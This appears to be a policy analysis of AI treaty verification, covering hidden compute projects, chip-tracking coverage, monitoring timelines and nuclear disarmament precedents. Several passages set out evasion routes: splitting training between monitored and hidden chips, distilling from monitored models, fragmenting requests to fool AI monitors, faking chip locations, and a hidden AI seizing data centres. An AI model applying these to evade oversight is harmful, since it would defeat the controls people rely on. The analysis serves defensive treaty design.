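The interval also covers only Chinese cheating. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an American project could reach 1.4% of the world's total by diverting 2% of their share. China would need its own estimate of how likely it would be to detect that diversion.

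### How other estimates compare

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that a government could declare, according to the summary of his July interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). This differs from the previous estimate because it describes only where the chips are, and the government might not declare all of those data centres.

Public data can't confirm the 99%, since Epoch AI had located only 46% of the world's AI chips by December 2026. The rest could well be in large data centres too. But about 17% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 belonged to owners outside the big named companies and China. Kokotajlo is right only if nearly all of that is also in large data centres, which depends heavily on the size cutoff for "large".

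Scher and colleagues claim much less. They write that it looks feasible to verifiably consolidate "the majority" of AI chips, but give no percentage. Five companies already own 71% of the chips, so a majority is a modest target, and it is far below what their own treaty requires. They say the remaining difficulty is giving each party justified confidence that the other isn't running a secret project on undeclared chips. The notes to the earlier version of the draft treaty set a higher goal of centralising all clusters above a small size and the "vast majority" of chips, without forecasting that it will be met.

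Other researchers doubt that searching for buildings would find the last few percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres for this reason. Hundreds of existing data centres have enough power to host part of a distributed cluster. A state with 500,000 H100s to hide could put 10,000 in each of 50 such buildings without needing new power lines.

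Baker and colleagues suggest checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms, and they expect inspectors to struggle with tightly secured sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres are, and it assesses heat, sound and visual surveillance as ways to find them. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether anyone could build such sites at the scale needed to train leading models, so this may be a minor problem.

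### The model of a hidden national project

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China cheats by running a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. The secret project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's chips, and about one chip for every 200 that do research in the open.

The 200 million figure is plausible. The world probably had around 50 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026, so the stock would have to double each year, which is slower than it has grown recently.

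A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement read the branch as implying that the hidden project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The plan's restrictions take full effect in early 2030, and the scenario's unrestrained race produces superintelligence in 2031, so the commenter asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the hidden project would have very little of it. Astral Codex Ten reports the same conclusion, that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

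Astral Codex Ten, however, describes a China that has hidden 1.5% of its computing power, six times the 0.25% in the branch. The likeliest explanation is that one number is close to a worst case and the other is a milder example:

| Hidden share of 200 million | H100-equivalents | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | Optimistic end of the 80% interval |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | The scenario's cheating branch |
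| 0.75% | 1.5 million | The project's median, before later detection |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | Pessimistic end of the 80% interval |
| 1.5% | 3 million | The share that Astral Codex Ten calls untracked |

The denominators may differ as well. If the 1.5% refers to China's chips, it comes to exactly 500,000 if China has a sixth of the world's total, or 300,000 if it has a tenth. Either way, the timeline that ends in 2044 is for half a million chips. A project with the median 1.5 million chips would presumably be faster, and one with 3 million faster still.

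The model also includes detection after the deal begins. By 2040 in the scenario, better lie detectors and monitoring technology have made both governments very confident that no secret effort exists. Even without those inventions, by the project's estimate, someone would very likely discover a secret effort with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though this is less certain.

### Does progress depend mainly on computing power?

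The delay will be long only if the hidden project cannot make up for its lack of chips with better methods. Several commenters doubted this. One expected researchers to discover, and probably publish, a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The commenter quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that researchers playing with toy models will make the decisive advances and that tens of thousands of actors could then train a superintelligence from scratch. If so, a register of large clusters would offer no protection.

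Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it comes from large experiments or pays off only in large training runs. In the scenario, the participating governments also try to slow research on algorithms by steering developers toward bigger training runs as the main source of improvement. Developers have less reason to look for better algorithms because they must publish what they find and can't profit much from it.

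A rough calculation shows how much is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose that 100 million monitored chips are doing research at the start of 2029, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by the same factor every year. The time until the hidden chips can do as much as those 100 million did is:

years = log(100 million ÷ hidden chips) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table uses the yearly factors of Rahman (1.5, with research restricted), Scher and colleagues (3) and Epoch AI (10, with research unrestricted).

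| Hidden H100-equivalents | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 500,000 | 13 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 million | 10 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 million | 8.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |

This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, and matching the research chips of 2029 isn't the same as gaining a decisive lead. It is also generous to the hidden project, since the 10-fold rate comes from a whole industry with millions of chips for experiments, and a small secret team could not improve its algorithms that fast by itself.

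Still, "more than a decade" is a reasonable answer only in the first column. The speed of algorithmic progress matters more than the number of hidden chips. Cutting the hidden stock from 3 million chips to 200,000 adds almost seven years if algorithms improve slowly, but only 14 months if they improve 10-fold a year. Better tracking therefore helps most in a treaty that also slows research.

Chip failure makes the slow column look better for the treaty. A commenter pointed out that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs 13 years would lose most of its original chips long before it finished and have to smuggle in replacements while auditors watched the factories. A project that needs two or three years wouldn't have this problem.

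### How much would the hidden project learn from others?

The second premise is that few new methods reach the hidden project. Plan A seems to contradict this, because it requires developers to publish their research. The scenario concedes that algorithms are information, which is hard to stop from spreading, and that under full transparency nobody tries to stop it.

The project would reduce what can leak by improving AI through more chips instead of better algorithms. It told the puzzled commenter that limiting what a secret project can learn is one of the main reasons for this approach. A hidden project can use published algorithms but not the chips in audited data centres. Some advances are also hard for it to use even when they are public, such as huge libraries of training tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale.

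This works only if governments can hold back algorithmic progress, and one commenter was pessimistic about that. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its model subtly smarter. American regulators, with 200 staff and a pile of unrelated complaints, would act only after everyone had copied the technique. The commenter guessed that such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that whoever was most willing to skirt the rules would come out ahead. That would fall far short of what Plan A needs. If algorithms now improve 10-fold a year, halving the pace would still leave them improving about threefold a year, the rate in the middle column of the table.

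Another proposal was to restrict the research itself, with security clearances, penalties for sharing results, and Chinese officials constantly present in American labs and vice versa. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter plan if governments had the will for it, but he worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. A different commenter raised the more basic objection that with officials from both countries in every lab, both governments would learn about any dangerous breakthrough, and these are the two governments best able to hide chips. Such secrecy would keep new methods from small groups, but it would do little against the hidden national project that the model is about.

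### Could it use the monitored chips?

The model's third premise is that the hidden project has only its own chips. But the monitored chips would run very capable AI systems, and Astral Codex Ten describes a plan to make those systems available to everyone in the world. Since customers' conversations with AI would stay private, a secret team could pose as an ordinary customer and ask a monitored model for help with its code.

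The hidden project could also train its own model on the monitored model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. One commenter on the announcement asked whether outsiders could obtain a model's abilities this way. If so, the project could start near the monitored models' level without repeating all the work behind them, then use its own chips for the remaining development, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

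A more ambitious cheater could split training between monitored and hidden chips. Much of modern training consists of having a model attempt millions of tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. The attempts take a lot of computing power and look like ordinary use of a model, so a state could run them on monitored chips, send the results to a hidden cluster that updates the weights, and load the new weights back into the monitored data centre. Plan A's defence is to restrict and check the data that enters and leaves the monitored data centre.

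How strict the checks must be follows from a simple sum:

effective hidden compute = hidden chips + (monitored chips ÷ slowdown)

Here the slowdown is the factor by which monitoring reduces the speed of forbidden training. Suppose a state has 500,000 hidden chips and 20 million monitored ones. If monitoring slows forbidden training 1,000-fold, the monitored chips add the equivalent of 20,000 hidden chips, an increase of only 4%. If it slows training only 10-fold, they add the equivalent of 2 million, making the hidden project five times as large. Even coverage of 99% or more is worth little if monitoring doesn't slow forbidden training enough, and past a certain point a treaty body would gain more from better monitoring than from finding more chips.

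Astral Codex Ten describes AIs from other companies and countries watching everything the most capable models do and reporting anything suspicious to people. This might catch a customer who openly asks for help with a forbidden training run, but it would be less reliable against one who breaks the project into harmless-looking pieces.

### Would a world with less computing power be safer?

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow so that the open projects stay far ahead of any secret one. In *Plan A*, a post on what needs further research, Larsen (2026), one of the plan's authors, relays a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson that the extra computing power is "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, developers could quickly use it for the research that the deal had prevented. Larsen suggests studying a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which he thinks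 would be easier to enforce.

A commenter on the announcement went further and proposed that governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines inside those factories. The commenter estimated that rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, so nobody could resume the race quickly.

Kokotajlo thought a general dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about hidden chips. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much of an advantage, because it would have 0.05% of a stock of 200 million. After a dismantling, the same project might be the most advanced AI project in the world. He imagined such a project in 2040, with algorithms 10 to 100 times better than in 2030. It would be only a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over restarting open development dragged on.

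The commenter replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip industry would probably not want a secret project, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering one, after which other states would bomb it. The commenter also argued that a hidden AI would be weaker in a world without advanced computers and robots, because it would have to build an industry before it could overpower anyone, and people would notice it doing so. Under Plan A, it could seize enormous data centres and armies of robots that already existed.

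Another participant rejected the first answer, arguing that a government can believe AI is very dangerous and still gain from having slightly stronger AI than its rival. Fear might therefore lead states to agree on a lower limit without removing the temptation to exceed it. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating.

Kokotajlo said that his team's models cover situations like this and that he didn't think the outcome was "obvious either way". That seems right given the available arguments. Destroying chips makes a hidden project larger relative to everyone else but leaves it less to take over, and which effect is stronger depends on how much an AI could achieve from a secret cluster alone. The dismantling plan clearly raises the coverage a treaty needs, since there would be no monitored chips to counter any that remained hidden.

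### How much weight the estimates can bear

Plan A presents its model as tentative. Larsen writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and that "we continue to have substantial uncertainty". He thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot. The numbers may also have changed since July. Timewell (2026), a company's guide to the scenario, reports that the plan's change log records updates to the supplements as late as 23 September, and advises readers to note the version when quoting a figure.

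The reassuring result also depends on when the deal starts. In replies to readers of Larsen's post, the project was optimistic about a deal that begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, as in the scenario, and more optimistic about an earlier one. Covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up its own development.

All these figures are expert judgements about a treaty that doesn't exist. A model can make the judgements consistent and show which of them matter most, but it can't make them more accurate. The main estimates also come from people who want an agreement. This doesn't make them wrong, and MIRI's claim about coverage is strikingly modest for an advocate, but a government sceptical of a deal would want its own analysts to redo the work.

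The AI Futures Project also drew on tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. These exercises can show how officials might react to a suspected violation, but not whether an inspector would find a real chip in a real building. Testing that would require one team to hide chips while another team tried to account for all of them using only the records and powers a treaty would provide.

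The most useful outside check is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, which relies on sales data instead of a model of Chinese behaviour. A million is 5% of the 20.2 million chips in their total, so coverage at the end of 2025 would have been about 95%, even if inspectors could have found an address for every traceable owner. The same million would be 2% of a stock of 50 million, still above the AI Futures Project's interval, and 0.5% of a stock of 200 million in 2029, well inside it.

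The two estimates can therefore both be right, but only if almost no new chips go missing between now and 2029. The world would add about 150 million H100-equivalents in that time. If 1.4% of them disappeared, which is the low end of the estimated rate of smuggling into China in 2025, another 2.1 million would be unaccounted for, bringing the total to about 1.5% of the world's stock. At the median rate of 3.6%, the total would be more than 3%.

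## How long locating, moving and monitoring the chips would take

A treaty that eventually found 98.5% of the world's AI chips could still fail if the search took years, because unmonitored chips would keep working in the meantime. Published estimates for locating, moving and monitoring the chips range from days to years.

| Step | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the largest sites | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
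| Collecting declarations | 100 to 120 days | Scher and colleagues |
| Switching chips off and sealing them | Days, once inspectors are on site | Inference, since it needs no new technology |
| Moving small clusters | 120 days, or longer if there is no space for them | Scher and colleagues |
| Installing monitoring equipment | One to two years to develop it, plus installation | Astral Codex Ten |
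| Searching for undeclared clusters | Two years for the smallest, then indefinitely | Scher and colleagues |

Many of these steps can overlap. Locating the largest sites is quick mainly because intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are already.

### Three timetables in one proposal

The MIRI agreement contains three conflicting timetables. Article V, the binding text, gives states 120 days to deal with every covered cluster. The notes on that article suggest stages instead, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Appendix D, which describes the search in detail, sets a faster schedule for large sites and a much slower one for small sites.

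| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Article V | Example in the notes | Appendix D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 10 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 40 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 120 | Not specified | Day 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 120 | Not specified | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Day 120 | Not specified | Year 2 |

The dates differ partly because Article V and its notes call for the chips to be declared and consolidated, while Appendix D mostly calls for authorities to have found the clusters and started monitoring them. The last row is harder to reconcile, because a state that kept exactly to Appendix D could be in breach of Article V from day 121, while it was still looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years seems the more realistic deadline for those clusters.

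Appendix D's deadlines roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each size range would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 12 days for 1,000 H100s, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. But clusters near the top of a range could exceed the limit well before their deadline. One with almost 10,000 H100s could complete eight runs of that size before day 10, and one with almost 1,000 could complete eight before day 100.

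The example in the notes leaves a larger gap, since a site with just under 100,000 H100s could go unmonitored for 40 days, long enough for about two-thirds of the Grok 4 training run. Such a run would be illegal from the start, but no monitors would be there to see it. For sites that large, Appendix D's schedule is clearly better.

Scher and colleagues worry that any staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Under Appendix D, the owner of a 500-chip cluster might have more than three months before an inspector arrived. A cluster that size has about 63 servers, which a couple of lorries could carry away.

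Several of the draft's other rules would make this riskier. Appendix D requires everyone to report covered clusters of any size to their own government from day 1. Personnel would also go to the major data centres at once to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity. Moving the chips without notice would also break Article V. If owners have to declare every cluster on day 1, only the inspections need to happen in stages. A false declaration would be a violation from that day, and a server maker's sales records could expose it months later.

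None of this would stop a government that is itself hiding the chips. But a single deadline wouldn't either, since the negotiations would give the government plenty of warning. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A already assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

### What has to happen before day one

Appendix D's first day follows a long period of preparation. By then, governments should be tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. They should also have equipped buildings for relocated chips with tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit network traffic, and trained the people who will supervise the transfers. Scher and colleagues also hope that AI companies will install security equipment in advance, so that inspectors only have to check it.

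Appendix C describes how the United States and China might get that far, as a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres.
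3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are being used.
4. They bring the treaty into force.
5. They use the time it buys to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The stages have no dates. The 120-day period starts in the fourth stage, so the total time from today depends mostly on how long the first three take. If the two countries skipped the exchange of data-centre locations, inspectors would have to find the data centres after signing.

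Appendix B lists preparations that governments could start immediately, without a deal, such as finding out where chips are, mapping smuggling routes, funding trial verification projects and setting up US-China hotlines on AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the United States to speed up work on verification technology. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worth it, but they argue that their preferred way of doing so would be impossible without preparation.

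### Moving chips or sealing them where they are

Scher and colleagues warn that consolidating the chips could take longer than locating them because the receiving sites might first have to add capacity. As a rough example, those sites would need room for 2 million H100-equivalents if states had to move about 4% of a world stock of 50 million. Nobody has measured how many chips are in small clusters or in buildings that inspectors couldn't secure, so the true number to be moved could be several times higher or lower.

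An H100 uses 700 watts by itself and about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server. Two million of them would need:

2,000,000 × 1.3 kilowatts = 2.6 gigawatts

Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI. The relocated chips would need spare space with nearly three times that much power.

Building that much from scratch would take years in the United States. Anthropic describes years-long delays for permits, transmission line approvals and grid connections. New gas plants might not help much, since the largest maker of gas turbines is reportedly sold out beyond 2030, according to the Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*. Building would be easier in China, which Anthropic reports added more than 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States.

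States could avoid most of this delay by using data centres that companies are already building for new chips. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the past year, the added chips needed very roughly 28 gigawatts, judging by the density of the largest sites. On that basis, the 2 million relocated chips would fill the capacity added in about five weeks. The owners would object, and some of the capacity would be in the wrong country.

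The transfers would also take a lot of work. If the average small cluster has 100 H100-equivalents, there are 20,000 clusters to move. Each transfer requires 14 days' notice, so the first could not happen until day 14, and states would then have to complete about 190 a day to finish by day 120. Inspectors have the right to watch every transfer.

Sealing the chips in place would avoid the transfers and the need for 2.6 gigawatts of space. The owner would cut the power, and inspectors would count the chips, seal the racks and install a camera. This would idle H100s worth about $60 billion at 2025 prices, so governments might have to offer compensation. But the world would lose only 4% of its AI computing power, which new chips would replace in about two weeks if production continued at its recent pace.

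But inspectors would then have to keep checking 20,000 small sites. With one seal per site, they would need nearly as many seals as the 23,000 that the IAEA has installed at the world's nuclear facilities. Sealed chips are also easy to put back to work if the treaty collapses. A sensible compromise would be to seal small clusters within the first few weeks and move them as space becomes available.

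Plan A faces a much bigger problem if it relocates nearly all chips, as Astral Codex Ten describes. Even at the five largest sites' average of 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 50 million H100-equivalents would need 45 gigawatts, or 48 data centres the size of Colossus 2. The relocation could happen quickly only if most existing data centres became licensed sites.

### Why monitoring takes longer than locating

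A rival can locate a data centre using records, images or informants, all of which exist today. Monitoring one requires distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones, often on the same chips, without learning the operator's secrets. The operator's government may also be trying to fool the monitors. Engineers have to design equipment for this monitoring, let skilled attackers try to defeat it, manufacture it in quantity and install it in working data centres.

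Inspectors can partly substitute for verification technology that has not yet been developed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. This would show that the chips haven't left, but not what they are computing. In the paper's assessment, the vast majority of the other methods it covers need years of research and development.

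Some partial monitoring methods are ready now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms, finds that cloud companies' billing records can already show who used how many chips and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

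Limiting the connections between chips is a more promising stopgap. Training normally needs much more data traffic between chips than running a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run models for customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would probably require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology.

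The limit would suit some treaties better than others. A group of 128 H100s could exceed the MIRI agreement's 10^24 FLOP cap in about three months, but would need more than a century to repeat the Grok 4 training run. The limit also has to be lower because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let distant sites train together over slower links.

For stronger monitoring, the published estimates are:

| Technology | Development time | Time to install widely |
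|---|---|---|
| Plan A's monitoring equipment | 1 to 2 years | Not specified |
| A secure processor added to each existing chip | Under 2 years for one design | 1 to 2 years, if someone is already tracking the chips |
| A full system for verifying rules in data centres | "Within a few years" | Included |
| Secure mechanisms inside new chips | 2 to 5 years | About 4 years |

The first estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten and covers only the time needed to get the technology ready. The second combines a development time from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with the time in which Scher and colleagues hope chips in general could be retrofitted. The added processor could record what is in the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

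The third estimate, by Ben Harack and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is for verification at scale. They rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their problem is harder than Plan A's because they assume that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses of AI.

The last row is the 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues. Ansari cites the same work for a development time of 18 months to 4 years. The figures may differ because development time depends on how much security the chips need. With either estimate, adding four years for new chips to spread gives a total within the range of five and a half to nine years. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are also the least mature, and worries that chip production may become less concentrated before they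 are ready.

### What engineers have built so far

By mid-2026, engineers had moved from designs to small trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot records network traffic and reruns some of the work to check that the operator described it truthfully. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

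These projects are useful, but a single rack is far smaller than a site like Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their estimate doesn't cover mass production or installation.

According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a LessWrong post, researchers have mostly agreed on a minimal system, which would check operators' declarations with devices fitted to existing data centres. The full technical descriptions were still forthcoming when the post appeared.

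*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system made from off-the-shelf parts. It says deployment should take weeks or months and cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware's price, ideally less than 1%. These are design goals rather than estimates of how long deployment would take. The system also needs guards or cameras around it and a long period of testing. If inspectors can't distinguish a software fault from cheating, a cheater can blame every anomaly on a fault, and an honest state may be falsely accused.

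In an exchange published with *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader of the draft objected that the design would not work if a state can build data centres the other side doesn't know about. The designer agreed and called chip tracking a separate problem that is more political than technical. The monitoring equipment could therefore be ready on time while the search for hidden chips is still unfinished.

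### Checking where a chip is from a distance

Remote location checks could make that search easier. A chip sends a signed reply to servers in known places, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from each one. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the request, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network can also cause delays.

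Some of the technology needed to monitor the chips already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a patchwork of security features that let computers prove which software they are running. It proposes extending these features to whole data centres and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

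Appendix D would require location tracking from day 1 on any existing chip that receives a performance or security update. This could work within months for ordinary companies, and it might expose some smuggled chips. It wouldn't reveal a secret government cluster, because the government could forgo updates and ignore location requests. A capable state might also fake a chip's location, so these checks can help inspectors but can't yet replace them.

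### How many inspectors it would take

The number of inspectors depends on how many sites need constant supervision. Epoch AI's 99 known sites, which hold 46% of the world's AI chips, are a reasonable minimum. For the upper end, we can use the 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, although many have no AI chips.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A treaty might need more at each large data centre, because operators can break a training limit overnight. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so two posts take about ten.

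| Sites | Two resident inspectors per site | Two inspectors always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| 335 | 670 | 3,350 |
| 1,325 | 2,650 | 13,250 |

The United States has roughly 55 nuclear plants, so at two resident inspectors each it needs about 110. Even the smallest figure in the table is nearly twice that, and many of the inspectors would have to work in a rival's country. The IAEA covers more than 700 nuclear facilities without permanent staff at each one by monitoring them between visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. Chip inspectors could do the same once they had equipment that reliably showed what chips were doing. Until then, they would need more people, or they could switch the chips off and rely on seals.

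Small clusters would add to the work. If there are 20,000 of them and a two-person team can check one each working day, checking them all within 120 calendar days would take about 470 inspectors. Supervising the transfers would take more people. Governments could use their own police and officials for much of this, but a rival government would want its own inspectors to accompany at least some of them.

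The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, although the United States and China could agree to raise the number. In the earlier example of a search among 30,000 data centres, there were 217 false alarms even when two detection methods had to agree. If all of those were in one country, checking them would take almost 11 years at that rate. Unless inspectors could rule out most suspicious sites by other means, the chips would be obsolete before the search for hidden clusters ended.

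### What custody is possible in weeks, months and years

A well-prepared treaty could have the largest data centres declared, counted and guarded within weeks. They could also be switched off and sealed, which is the only strong form of custody available that early. These measures would cover at least the 46% of chips at publicly known sites, and probably much more, since intelligence agencies know of others.

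Owners could declare smaller clusters within months, and inspectors could seal many of them in that time. Some clusters could move to larger sites, but finishing the moves by day 120 looks optimistic unless governments have reserved space in advance. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips would probably take the two years that Appendix D allows.

Setting up monitoring for most of the world's chips while they run would take years. It seems plausible that equipment added to existing data centres could be ready two to four years after serious work begins, if the more optimistic estimates are right and installation takes another year or two. Secure mechanisms inside the chips would take longer.

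If governments signed a treaty before the equipment was ready, its first few years would therefore be difficult. The MIRI agreement's rule on unverifiable chips could shut down many of the chips that run today's AI services. Plan A would have to rely on people and partial methods until its equipment arrived. Governments could shorten this period by paying for the engineering now. In the scenario by Larsen and five co-authors, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Equipment that takes one to two years to develop could be ready by then if work began in earnest in early 2027, but installation at hundreds of sites would probably be unfinished.

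## What past disarmament programmes achieved, and how fast

Nobody has tried to take custody of a whole country's AI chips, but several states have given up weapons under a deadline. They usually took months or a few years to hand over the weapons they had declared, and finding out whether they had declared everything took much longer.

| Programme | Known or declared stock | Deadline | Handover finished | Basis for judging completeness | What turned up later |
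|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | Six bombs and parts of a seventh | None from outside | September 1991, after 18 months | Production records, site visits, interviews | No more bombs |
| Iraq, chemical and biological weapons and missiles | 48 missiles and tens of thousands of chemical munitions | 15 days to declare | June 1994 for most chemical weapons | Inspections, seized papers, a defector's documents | 85 more missiles, a biological programme, about 5,000 old chemical munitions |
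| Syria, chemical weapons | 1,300 tonnes | Mid-2014 | June 2014 (removed), January 2016 (destroyed) | Declarations, samples, inspections | Sarin attacks in 2017, dozens of bombs and rockets in 2026 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, Soviet warheads | About 3,400 long-range warheads and several thousand smaller ones | July 1992 for small warheads, June 1996 for Ukraine's long-range ones | May 1992 (small), November 1996 (all) | Russia's own records | 600 kg of poorly guarded bomb-grade uranium |
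| Australia, banned guns | Unknown | 12 months | September 1997, about 650,000 guns | Surveys and estimates | An estimated 260,000 illegal guns |

### Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The battlefield warheads were all in Russia by May 1992, two months ahead of schedule. Moving the long-range warheads took until November 1996, partly because Ukraine bargained for security assurances, compensation and reactor fuel. After Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal in January 1994, moving Ukraine's roughly 1,900 long-range warheads took less than two and a half years.

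It helped that Moscow kept control over launching the long-range weapons, even after Ukraine took over the administration of the forces on its soil in 1992. The closest equivalent for chips would be a company collecting servers from someone else's data centre while still controlling them remotely. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) points out that no international body systematically verified the withdrawal, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether every warhead was returned. Other states had to trust Russia's count, though Russia had a strong interest in getting every warhead back.

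A complete list of warheads would also have left out the material for making new ones. In 1994 the United States secretly flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, where it was poorly guarded. That was enough for more than 20 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 25 kg each.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa's president ordered the destruction of the country's nuclear bombs in February 1990. By September 1991 technicians had removed the enriched uranium from all of them and melted it down. South Africa then signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA and declared its nuclear material. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the declaration didn't mention the weapons programme. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that South Africa had no obligation to say what the material had been for.

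To check whether the declaration was complete, inspectors had to work out how much bomb-grade uranium the country could have made. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant concentrates it in one stream and leaves depleted uranium in another, so the amounts should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

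If more uranium-235 went into an enrichment plant than its records can account for, some of the product may be hidden. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants. These may have arisen because managers had thought depleted uranium was worth little and hadn't measured it carefully. If a plant left 1,000 tonnes of depleted uranium, misjudging its uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points would create a discrepancy of 100 kg, enough for four bombs.

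Inspectors went through thousands of operating records from the plant that had made South Africa's bomb-grade uranium, including its electricity use since 1980, which narrowed the gap between the plant's possible output and the declared amount. The rules required South Africa to keep only five years of records, but many went back to the mid-1970s. In September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* concluded that the two amounts were consistent.

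The 1992 inspections also show that a finding of "no evidence" can be correct and still reveal little. Inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a building that the air force said it used for storage. They found no evidence of nuclear tests, and none had taken place. But South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site. The IAEA described the shafts only in 1993, after the president had revealed the weapons programme. In the week before that announcement, the government had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents.

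A reasonable rival could have been fairly confident in South Africa's disarmament by 1995. Kelley says that the scope of the dismantling was clear within six months and that the IAEA finished checking the original declaration in 1995. The IAEA didn't formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* (Minty, 2011) puts the total at "nearly 18 years". That figure overstates the technical difficulty, because the IAEA gives this formal conclusion only to states that accept broader inspection rights, which South Africa did in 2002.

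### How the IAEA judges completeness

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether declarations were correct. Inspectors measured the material at declared facilities and tacitly assumed that the list of facilities was complete. Then Iraq, whose declared sites they had been inspecting, turned out to have a secret weapons programme. The drafters of the IAEA's standard agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state reported. The agreement therefore already allowed the agency to look for undeclared material, but the agency had made little use of this power.

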